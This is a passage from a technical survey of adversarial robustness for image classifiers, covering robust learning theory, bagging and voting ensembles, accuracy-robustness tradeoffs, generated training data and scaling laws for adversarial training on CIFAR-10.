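where m is the margin on the unaltered input. Training minimizes a version of the right side for several classes. Like TRADES, it combines an ordinary loss with a penalty on changes in the network's output. Awasthi and colleagues proved that TRADES lacks consistency on some learning problems. They report higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at 8/255.

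Consistency may not explain this improvement. The underlying guarantee has an extra term that depends on how far the best classifier in the class falls short of the best choice at each input separately. Under attack, neighbouring inputs can require different answers, so this term may stay positive even when the loss reaches its minimum.

For images, a larger problem is that networks do not get close to the lowest possible robust loss on new data. The plain ResNet-18 has 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its robust error on test images is at least 55.7% and its average robust loss there is at least 0.39. Robust overfitting can widen this gap. A consistent surrogate would not fix the problem, because consistency concerns the true average loss, not how well a network generalizes from a limited training set.

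The choice of surrogate matters more when a network can't fit all its examples robustly. This happens in certified training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where even clean accuracy is only 50% to 56%. Suppose one network has a robust logistic loss of 0.6 on each of ten examples, and another has 0.1 on nine of them and 3 on the tenth. The first makes no robust errors and the second makes one, but the second has the lower average loss, 0.39 against 0.6. A ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.1 ranks them correctly, at 0 and 0.1. However, its gradient is zero on the tenth example, so it provides no direction for correcting the second network's error.

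## Whether a single robust loss minimizer is enough

Even a perfect loss function only helps a trainer reach the lowest robust error on the training examples, and the classifier may still fail on new ones. To study this problem separately, theorists assume the trainer can carry out robust empirical risk minimization (RERM). RERM picks a classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set out of a fixed class, such as all networks of one architecture. Adversarial training approximates RERM in practice.

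In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified every training image correctly even under PGD attacks, but only 47% of attacked test images. Either the training set was too small, or picking a single classifier from the hypothesis class is the wrong way to use the data. Both explanations have theoretical support.

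### Some terms from learning theory

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the study of how many examples a learner needs to get close, with high probability, to the best classifier in a class, whatever the distribution of the data. Without an attacker, the answer depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, the class of all classifiers that answer +1 to the right of some threshold on a line and −1 to the left has d = 1. These classifiers can give a single point either label, but for two points they can never label the left one +1 and the right one −1.

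If some classifier in the class makes no errors (the realizable setting), a learner needs about *d*/*a* examples to get its error below *a*. If none does (the agnostic setting), it needs about *d*/*a*² examples to get its error within *a* of the best classifier's. Without an attacker, choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors is nearly optimal.

The dual VC dimension d\* swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in the class for which suitable inputs produce every possible combination of answers. It is always below 2^(d+1). Some classes reach 2^(d+1) − 1, but for linear classifiers d\* is about the same as d.

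A proper learner, such as RERM, always returns a member of the class, while an improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote over several members.

### Extra examples in a Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require more data even for a very simple distribution. Each input has k values, which follow a fixed pattern in class +1 and its negative in class −1, with independent Gaussian noise added to each value. If the standard deviation of the noise is a small constant times k^(1/4), the linear classifier with weights w = yx, built from a single labelled example x, has an ordinary error of at most 1%. For a robust error of 1% under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, averaging yx over about ε²√k examples is enough. No learner can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√k/log k examples the expected robust error is close to 50%.

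The formula for the worst margin of a linear classifier explains the difference. Suppose k = 10,000, the pattern consists of +1s and −1s, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A classifier built from one example gives new inputs an average margin of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it rarely errs. But an attacker with ε = 0.5 lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The noise in w makes ‖w‖₁ about 41,000, so the margin falls by about 20,000 and almost every answer becomes wrong. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in w and lowers ‖w‖₁ to about 15,000. The average margin under attack is then about 2,500, with a standard deviation of about 900, and the robust error is below 1%.

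How many extra training examples robustness requires depends on the data. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs only one example, since a small perturbation can't change a rounded value. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this is one reason robustness is easier on MNIST, where most pixels are almost fully black or white.

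### A class on which RERM fails

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails, however many examples it gets. This happens even when the class contains a classifier with no robust errors.

The smallest version has three classifiers and three inputs, A, B and C, all labelled +1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. The classifier f_A outputs −1 at a single point in the perturbation set of A and +1 everywhere else, and f_B and f_C do the same for B and C. Suppose only two of the three inputs ever occur, equally often, and the learner has seen one example, A. Both f_B and f_C are robust on A. If the other input is B, f_C has a robust error of 0% and f_B has a robust error of 50%. If it is C, the reverse is true. The learner cannot tell which it is, so if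 B and C are equally likely, its robust error averages at least 25%.

For a learner that sees n examples, the construction uses 3n inputs, only 2n of which occur. For every choice of n inputs, the class contains a classifier that fails on exactly those n, at points where no other classifier answers −1. A proper learner has to pick one of these classifiers without knowing which of the unseen inputs occur. For some choice of the 2n inputs, the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues then combined the classes for all n into one class on which proper learners fail at every sample size.

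The VC dimension of each of these classes is at most 1 because no two classifiers output −1 at the same point. A VC dimension of 2 would require two points that the class can label in every combination. One classifier would then output −1 at both points and another would output −1 at only the first, so two classifiers would output −1 at the first point. The VC dimension therefore does not reflect how many weak points an attacker can choose from.

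At any point, at most one classifier in the class outputs −1, so a majority vote over any three different classifiers is correct everywhere. The vote is not in the class, so only an improper learner can return it.

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner succeeds on every class with finite VC dimension, for every choice of perturbation sets. Their learner runs RERM on many small subsets of the training data and combines the results by boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. Their bound on the number of examples grows with d × d\*, up to logarithmic factors, and this product can be exponential in d. The learner also needs on the order of n^d runs of RERM. Montasser and colleagues acknowledged that it might be impractical and suggested studying simpler voting methods.

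This result left open whether RERM falls short in the same way for any particular neural network architecture. The complete failure requires an infinite class of classifiers. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) proved in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that if a robust classifier exists among finitely many candidates, RERM finds a good one from a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates. A network with 11 million 32-bit weights has at most 2^(352 million) settings, so RERM would succeed with enough examples, but the guarantee requires hundreds of millions of them.

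### Voting over resampled training sets

In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that a much simpler improper learner needs a number of examples only linear in d. It uses bagging, a standard technique that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and lets them vote:

1. Choose a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, and take the first t training examples.
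2. Draw t examples from these at random, with replacement.
3. Run RERM on the drawn examples.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the order of d\* times and return the majority vote.

In the realizable setting, the robust error of this vote is of order d/n.

Voting helps because the attacker needs a single perturbation that fools half the classifiers at once. A perturbation that fools one RERM classifier might not fool another, even if a different perturbation would. Montasser proved that for all but a small share of test examples, no perturbation fools more than a small fraction of the classifiers that RERM produces from random samples.

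The number of runs can't be much smaller in general. For every d, Montasser constructed classes with d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that runs RERM fewer than d\* times can have a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. For d = 10, avoiding this takes at least 2,047 runs. Without an attacker, a vote over three classifiers is enough.

The proof of this limit shows that if there are fewer than d\* returned classifiers, there are two inputs with opposite correct labels such that each classifier gives both inputs the same label. One classifier may output +1 on both and another −1 on both. No combination of the classifiers' outputs can then determine which input has which label.

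Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently reached the same rate in the realizable setting and published it in September. They also found the best possible rate in the agnostic setting, where Montasser's bound has extra logarithmic factors. Let R\* be the lowest robust error in the class. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, their learner's robust error is at most

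$$R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

where C is a constant that does not depend on the class, the data or the perturbation sets. Ordinary learning has the same rates up to constant factors.

Binomial bagging keeps each training example with probability ½, runs robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) on the examples it keeps, and combines the classifiers from all possible subsets. In the realizable setting, it takes a simple majority vote. In the agnostic setting, it uses held-out examples to choose the share of votes required for a label.

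### The counting argument

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realizable setting starts with n training examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. They leave out each example in turn, apply binomial bagging to the other n − 1, and attack the resulting vote on the example left out. For each successful attack, they fix one perturbed input that the vote misclassifies. The claim is that the number of successful attacks, q, is at most 60d, however large n is.

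**Many subsets produce many errors.** Suppose the vote fails when example i is left out. Half of all 2ⁿ subsets of the training set omit i, and on at least half of those, RERM returns a classifier that errs on the fixed perturbed version of i. So at least a quarter of all subsets give a classifier that errs on this input. This holds for each of the q failures, so averaged over all subsets, the classifier errs on at least q/4 of the q perturbed inputs.

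Let g be the share of subsets whose classifiers make at least q/5 errors. These classifiers make at most q errors each, and the others make fewer than q/5. The average number of errors is therefore at most gq + (1 − g)q/5. Since this average is also at least q/4, g must be at least 1/16.

**No pattern with many errors can occur often.** If a subset contains example i, RERM returns a classifier that is right on every allowed perturbation of i, including the fixed one. So a classifier that errs on r particular perturbed inputs must come from a subset that omits all r of those examples, and only a fraction 2⁻ʳ of subsets do. Any pattern with at least q/5 errors therefore comes from at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets.

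The VC dimension limits how many patterns exist. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of errors on q inputs when q is at least d. Together, the patterns with at least q/5 errors have to account for 1/16 of all subsets, so

$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^{d}$$

The left side grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows only polynomially. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610. The inequality fails for every q above 60d, so q is at most 60d.

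A left-out example has the same distribution as a new one, so the expected robust error of binomial bagging on n − 1 examples is at most 60d/n. For d = 10 and n = 60,000, this bound is 1%. Hanneke and Shaeiri combine the votes from training sets of many different sizes to get a bound that holds with high probability, not just on average. The exact vote would require 2ⁿ runs of RERM, but a random sample of subsets of each size is enough, and the number of subsets needed per size grows only with d\* and log n. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, whereas boosting must train its classifiers one after another.

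The argument also shows when a single classifier is enough. Suppose there is a number p such that, for any collection of classifiers from the class, some classifier in the class agrees with the collection's majority vote at every point where fewer than a fraction 1/p of the collection disagrees with that vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a proper learner then reaches a robust error of order (p·d·log p)/n in the realizable setting. No such p exists for the class on which RERM fails, because a vote over many of its classifiers is nearly unanimous at every point, but no single classifier in the class matches that vote everywhere.

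### Worst-case and distribution-specific costs

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning for a distribution-free guarantee. This is compatible with robustness requiring many more examples in the Gaussian model, because a distribution-free guarantee has to cover the hardest data for the class. Linear classifiers on k values have a VC dimension of about k, so in the worst case a learner needs on the order of k examples with or without an attacker. On the much easier Gaussian data, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy and about √k are enough for robust accuracy, both well below k. Bubeck and colleagues had already noted that a general-purpose algorithm can learn a robust classifier for the Gaussian model from a number of examples proportional to k.

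The 2026 results rule out only an increase in the number of examples needed in the worst case, so for a particular data set such as CIFAR-10, robustness may still require many more examples than ordinary accuracy.

### Voting over adversarially trained networks

These results suggest a form of post-processing in which several robust networks are trained separately and then vote. The theory gives little indication of how much this would help a deep network. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the bound 60d/n is below 100% only if the VC dimension d is less than about 833. Large networks can usually fit any labelling of those images, which means their class has a VC dimension of at least 50,000. The proof also requires each classifier to be right on every perturbation of its own training examples, but adversarial training only makes a network resist the attack used in training, and finding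 the worst-case perturbation is NP-hard.

The available experiments are small and fairly old, but in several of them, combining networks improved robustness. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, combined CIFAR-10 networks and attacked them at 8/255. Adding the class scores of three TRADES networks trained from different starting weights raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.1% to 56.4%. For three networks trained with MART, a later variant of TRADES, the gain was less than one percentage point.

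Combining networks trained by different methods improved accuracy under attack only when the networks voted. When Devvrit and colleagues added up the scores of one TRADES, one MART and one PGD-trained network, accuracy fell to 51.9%, compared with 54.9% for the best of the three alone. On the images altered by the attack on this sum, the TRADES network alone was right 65.5% of the time, the MART network 66.8% and the PGD-trained network 48.8%. The PGD-trained network was often wrong by a large enough margin to outweigh the other two. A majority vote, which gives each network equal weight, reached 57.3%. The best three of seven available networks reached 59.8%.

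The gain came from networks with different weak points, as in the theory. Devvrit and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the PGD perturbations for two networks averaged 0.49 when both were trained with TRADES, and 0.20 when one was trained with TRADES and the other with PGD. Attacks on networks trained by different methods were therefore less similar.

A vote has no useful gradient, so these figures depend on attacks that Devvrit and colleagues had to design. Their strongest attack repeatedly targets whichever network is closest to switching from the correct label to a wrong one. The tests were careful for their time, but a better attack on the vote could reduce the gain of two to five points.

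Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, reached a less favourable conclusion about combining finished networks. They built pairs of CIFAR-10 networks whose output probabilities are averaged, and compared training each network separately on attacks against it with training both together on attacks against the average. They attribute the robustness of their ensembles to the joint training, and found that a jointly trained pair was more robust than a single network with about as many weights. Joint training treats the pair as one larger network, so this result is not evidence for post-processing. Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes may explain part of the difference from Devvrit and colleagues' results.

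An ensemble can also trade some of its robustness for clean accuracy. *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context* (2020) combined eight networks, each trained against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.22. The ensemble was as robust as a single network trained against attacks of size 0.5, and its clean accuracy was 6.4% higher.

None of these experiments tests the method in the theorems, which also varies the training data. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017) used bagging, but with ordinary training, and Devvrit and colleagues point out that its attacks were weak. Resampling also leaves fewer distinct images for training each network, since a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of them and binomial bagging keeps half. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would improve robustness on new data or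 reduce robust overfitting.

### Building a robust learner from an ordinary one

RERM is a difficult optimization problem, so a method that needs only an ordinary learning algorithm would be useful. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, showed how to turn an ordinary learner into a robust one. The inner part of their procedure lists every allowed perturbation of every training example, each with its correct label. It trains the ordinary learner on a sample from this list, lowers the weight of the entries that the resulting classifier gets right, and repeats. After enough rounds, at least five ninths of the classifiers are right on each entry, so their majority vote has no robust errors on the training set. An outer round of boosting uses this inner procedure in place of RERM and extends the guarantee to new data.

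The number of training examples needed does not depend on the number of perturbations per example, but the number of calls to the ordinary learner grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of perturbations. Montasser and colleagues proved that some dependence on the logarithm is unavoidable. A CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible perturbations. The natural logarithm of that number is about 8,700, and the square of the logarithm is about 76 million. The procedure also has to list every perturbation, so it is practical only for small perturbation sets.

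The wrapper also needs access to the learning algorithm, which it runs repeatedly on new data, whereas denoised smoothing needs only one trained classifier. But denoised smoothing guarantees only that an answer is stable within some radius. As Montasser and colleagues point out, the answer may be wrong and the radius too small, so a low ordinary error does not ensure a low robust error. Their wrapper does guarantee a low robust error, as long as the class contains a perfectly robust classifier.

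### Computational hardness

Probably no efficient wrapper works for every task. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a classification task that a linear classifier solves efficiently when there is no attacker. The number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier for this task grows only polynomially with the number of input values, but finding one takes a broad family of algorithms exponentially many steps.

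Statistical query algorithms use only averages over the data, such as the average gradient of a loss, rather than individual examples. Each query returns an average with a small error. Gradient descent, logistic regression and support vector machines all work this way. Bubeck and colleagues took high-dimensional Gaussian data and hid two well-separated distributions in a few random directions. Many of the averages that describe these distributions match those of a Gaussian, so most queries give almost no information about the hidden directions. Even if the error in each answer is exponentially small, a statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn a robust classifier for this data.

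The result does not cover algorithms that use individual examples in other ways, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, although Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for those too. They suggest that computational limits, more than a lack of data, may explain why trained classifiers are vulnerable. Their proof shows this is possible for an artificial task, but nobody knows whether it is also true of photographs. The low robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could equally mean that researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.

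## Accuracy, data and compute: how far the gap can close

Low robust accuracy could also come from the data, which may not allow any classifier, however it is trained, to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a classification task they constructed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

Each input in the task has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, in 95% of cases and is its opposite in the rest. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a single weak feature carries almost no information about the label. The average of many weak features is much more informative. With 900 of them and η = 0.1, the average is centred at 0.1 times the label with a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

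Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from each weak feature of an input labelled +1 moves the centre of their average from 0.1 to −0.1, so the average almost always has the wrong sign. The attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No classifier can have 99% clean accuracy and also be robust here. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, so a classifier with at most 1% total error must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of those inputs. Under attack, an input whose strong feature is right has weak features that point to the wrong label, which makes it indistinguishable from one of those ordinary inputs. The classifier therefore follows the weak features at the same rate and is right at most a fifth of the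 time. These inputs make up 95% of the total. On the other 5%, every feature points to the wrong label under attack, and getting any of them right would lower clean accuracy further. Robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a clean accuracy of 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to δp/(1 − p).

More data would not help, since the proof also applies to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution. This obstacle therefore differs from the one in the sample-complexity results, where enough examples always lead to a robust classifier if one exists.

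### How far apart real classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images are not like this. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table shows the smallest distances, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For the last two datasets, they left out a few duplicates and very noisy images.

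| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual budget | Training-set distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

On CIFAR-10, training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, or 54 steps out of 255. An attack moves a training image at most 8 steps, so the image stays at least 46 steps from every training image of another class. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest training image would therefore label any attacked training image correctly. Yang and colleagues proved more generally that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier based on the distance to each class has perfect accuracy and perfect robustness at radius r.

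Building that classifier requires knowing where every possible member of each class lies, and a finite sample can look well separated even when the underlying classes overlap. The task of Tsipras and colleagues is an example. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with 900 weak features, the closest two inputs with different labels would typically be about 3.3 apart, because at least one feature nearly always differs a lot. This is 16 times the attacker's budget of 0.2, while the ratio for CIFAR-10 is 7. The sample would easily pass the separation test, although no classifier for the task is both accurate and robust on new inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets and not the distributions behind them. Their measurements show that accuracy and robustness are compatible on the images in those datasets, but not whether they are compatible on new ones.

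In their training experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD attacks correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images and 93% of attacked ones. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%, while an ordinarily trained network correctly classified 93.8% of unaltered test images. The robust network was therefore both accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, and lost accuracy only on images it had not seen. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and stresses the amount of training data.

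If poor generalization is the cause, methods that improve generalization should raise both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. With TRADES on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both also rose with TRADES on CIFAR-10, though clean accuracy rose only a little. With plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points but accuracy under attack fell slightly.

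Tsipras and colleagues found a pattern that fits their own explanation better. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the advantage disappeared and then reversed. But they didn't go beyond the standard training sets, and later results with far more images suggest the opposite trend.

### The accuracy gap in published models

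Papers on robust training usually compare a new model's clean accuracy with that of earlier robust models, so readers can't see how far it falls below an ordinary classifier's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the robust models' mean shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points. "Same architecture" means an ordinarily trained network of the same design, or of a related design if Bunzel found no published figure for the same one.

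| Benchmark | Robust models | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind the same architecture | Exact matches only | Ten most robust, behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The comparison with the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy an organization gives up by choosing a robust classifier. It overstates the accuracy lost to robust training itself, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures. On ImageNet, more than half of the 17.9-point gap disappears when the architecture is the same.

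Comparing by architecture also has weaknesses. In 94 of the 184 matches, the ordinary network is a stand-in with a different architecture. For WideResNet-70-16, a 70-layer network used in many of the record-setting models, the stand-in has 40 layers, is half as wide, and reaches 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network of the full size might do better, which would make the true gap larger. Many robust models also train on extra images not used for the ordinary networks, which hides some of the accuracy lost to robustness. The leading ℓ2 model has 95.5% clean accuracy, slightly more than its stand-in, but this is poor evidence that robustness did not reduce its accuracy.

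The averages cover models from as early as 2018, and the gap has narrowed since. The mean clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 84.6% in 2020 to 91.4% in 2024 on CIFAR-10, and from 60.3% to 77.4% on ImageNet.

### Extra and generated training images

Much of this progress on CIFAR-10 came from more training images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, started from the observation that a robust answer is above all a stable one, and that checking stability needs no label. Their method has three steps:

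1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a robust classifier with TRADES on both sets.

They selected 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Accuracy under the strongest attack they tried rose to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. AutoAttack did not exist yet, so the accuracies under attack may be somewhat high. On SVHN, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones added at most one point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) likewise found that on CIFAR-10, unlabelled images bring over 95% of the gain from labelled ones.

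As a control, Carmon and colleagues used the same extra images for ordinary training, without any attack. Clean accuracy reached 96.4%, but accuracy under attack was 0%, so extra data helps robustness only if the training method is designed to produce it. The robust classifier's clean accuracy was 6.7 points lower. Because both classifiers had the same images, this difference is a cleaner estimate of the accuracy lost to robustness than most of Bunzel's matches give.

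The extra images can be generated by a model. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained a diffusion model on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, generated new images with it, and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. Adding a million generated images raised the accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 under attack from 57.1% to 63.6%, and adding a hundred million raised it to 66.1%. With the larger set, an 18-layer network reached 58.5%, more than the much larger WideResNet reached without generated images.

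A generator can help even when it has seen only the original training set. Gowal and colleagues argue that adversarial training needs images that differ from the ones it already has. To check whether new images differ, they used a separate network to find each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other new images. When they blended pairs of training images, a common way to enlarge a training set, 90% of the results were closest to a training image. For the diffusion model, 29% were closest to a training image, 29% to a test image and 42% to another generated image, so its output adds variety that the training set lacks.

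They also give conditions under which generated images are enough to train a network of unlimited size. The labelling classifier must be right on real images, the generator must almost never produce an adversarial example for that classifier, and every kind of real image must have some chance of being generated. The images don't have to be realistic, and even blurry ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class added 0.9 points. The robust network still reached 59.8% when the labelling classifier was only 74.5% accurate.

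Better generators still help real networks, whose size is limited. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training procedure but used a newer diffusion model. A medium-sized network trained with a million images from the new model reached the same robust accuracy (63.4%) as one trained with a hundred million from the old model, and its clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher. The table shows results for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

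| Images added to the 50,000 originals | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million, older diffusion model | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| 100 million, older diffusion model | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million, newer diffusion model | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Both accuracies rise in every row. Clean accuracy rose by 8 points while robustness rose by 13.6, but it should have fallen if the conflict described by Tsipras and colleagues already limited networks on CIFAR-10. Most of the clean accuracy lost to robustness in the first row was therefore due to a shortage of data. This does not rule out a real conflict at accuracies higher than any network has reached.

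The gains are smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the best network of Wang and colleagues reached 42.7% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.9 points from five million generated images. ImageNet already has more than a million real images, so they enlarged the training set by a much smaller factor than on CIFAR-10.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

To estimate how far this can go, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They varied image quality by using three generators and changing the number of denoising steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception distance F, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when the two match. Their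 main formula predicts the loss on attacked test images from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D, and F. With their fitted values it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. Worse images raise the floor and reduce how much there is to gain from adding more of them. A separate straight-line fit converts the loss to accuracy under a PGD attack:

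$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

According to the formula, earlier record networks were too large for the number of images they trained on. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for Wang and colleagues' network with 267 million. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network with 366 million parameters on 300 million different generated images, using some of them twice for a total of 500 million. It reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images.

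For that network, with F = 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. Their sum, 0.695, converts to an accuracy of 73.6%. The formula is accurate to within about a point at the largest scale tested, since the PGD attack it is based on gives figures about one point higher than AutoAttack.

By the same numbers, further scaling would gain little because the floor already makes up four fifths of the loss. Halving the first term takes a network 18 times as large, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Doing both would multiply the computation by more than 350 and raise accuracy by only five points. Even before scaling, adversarial training with ten attack steps takes nine times the computation of ordinary training per update, by Bartoldson and colleagues' count. This is a little less than the elevenfold estimate given earlier because the attack steps do not need gradients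 for the weights.

With unlimited parameters and images, only the floor remains in the formula. For perfect images (F = 0), the floor is 0.48 and accuracy levels off at 89.8%, which Bartoldson and colleagues report as a plateau "near 90%". For images from the best generator they had, the formula gives a plateau of about 84%. A second formula, which they designed to describe overfitting to poor images, fits the data about as well but gives a limit of 87% for perfect images. The plateau is therefore uncertain by several points even if the approach is right. F is also an imperfect measure of how useful images are for training. Gowal and colleagues found that one generator had a better F than the diffusion model (2.57 against 3.15) but led to lower robust accuracy (58.2% against 60.7%).

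Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their record, and 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do it. They assume the same family of networks and the same training method on one dataset, and extrapolate across almost nine orders of magnitude. The estimate is a good reason not to rely on scaling this method, but it is only weak evidence about methods that use data or computation more efficiently.

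The leaderboard can't be used to test the law at larger scales. When Bunzel used it in July 2026, its newest model was from 2024, and the top CIFAR-10 model for the ℓ∞ norm was Bartoldson and colleagues' network with the MeanSparse modification.

### Perturbed images that no longer fit their labels

To explain the plateau below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the images. AutoAttack had fooled their record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions of these images and later the originals, without a time limit. On average, they classified about 64% of the attacked versions correctly. If people also correctly classified every attacked image that the network did, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%.

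Some of the attacked images had visibly changed. In one, a horse looked like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues added GPT-4 as a fourth rater and counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. In the rest, the object had become hard to recognize.

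This complicates the argument from separated classes. Two CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes are at least 54 steps apart, but an attacker does not have to reach another photograph. Eight steps can be enough to turn a horse into something that people would call a dog. A classifier based on distance would still label it "horse" and count as robust, while one that labels it "dog", as people would, would count as wrong. Near the top of the scale, classifiers may therefore score higher on the benchmark by disagreeing with human judgement. The usual budget of 8/255 rests on the assumption that the label stays the same throughout the perturbation set, which is sometimes false for images this small.

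The human figure is only a rough estimate, however. The three raters were team members with no special training for the task. They never saw the attacked images that the network got right, and any mistakes on those would lower the 90.5%. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the originals, so roughly three of the nine and a half points lost were not caused by the attack. The attack was also designed to fool a network, and one designed to fool people might succeed more often, so the figure does not measure human robustness in the sense used for classifiers.

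The close match between the human figure and the predicted plateau is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plateau could equally be 87%. The study does establish that many attacked images are ambiguous or misleading, so 100% accuracy is the wrong target at this perturbation budget.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Since the raters examined only the network's errors, the removal could only help the network. A fairer version would have people check a random sample of all attacked images. Even with these generous figures, the network is 17 points behind the human estimate, so invalid images account for only part of the gap.

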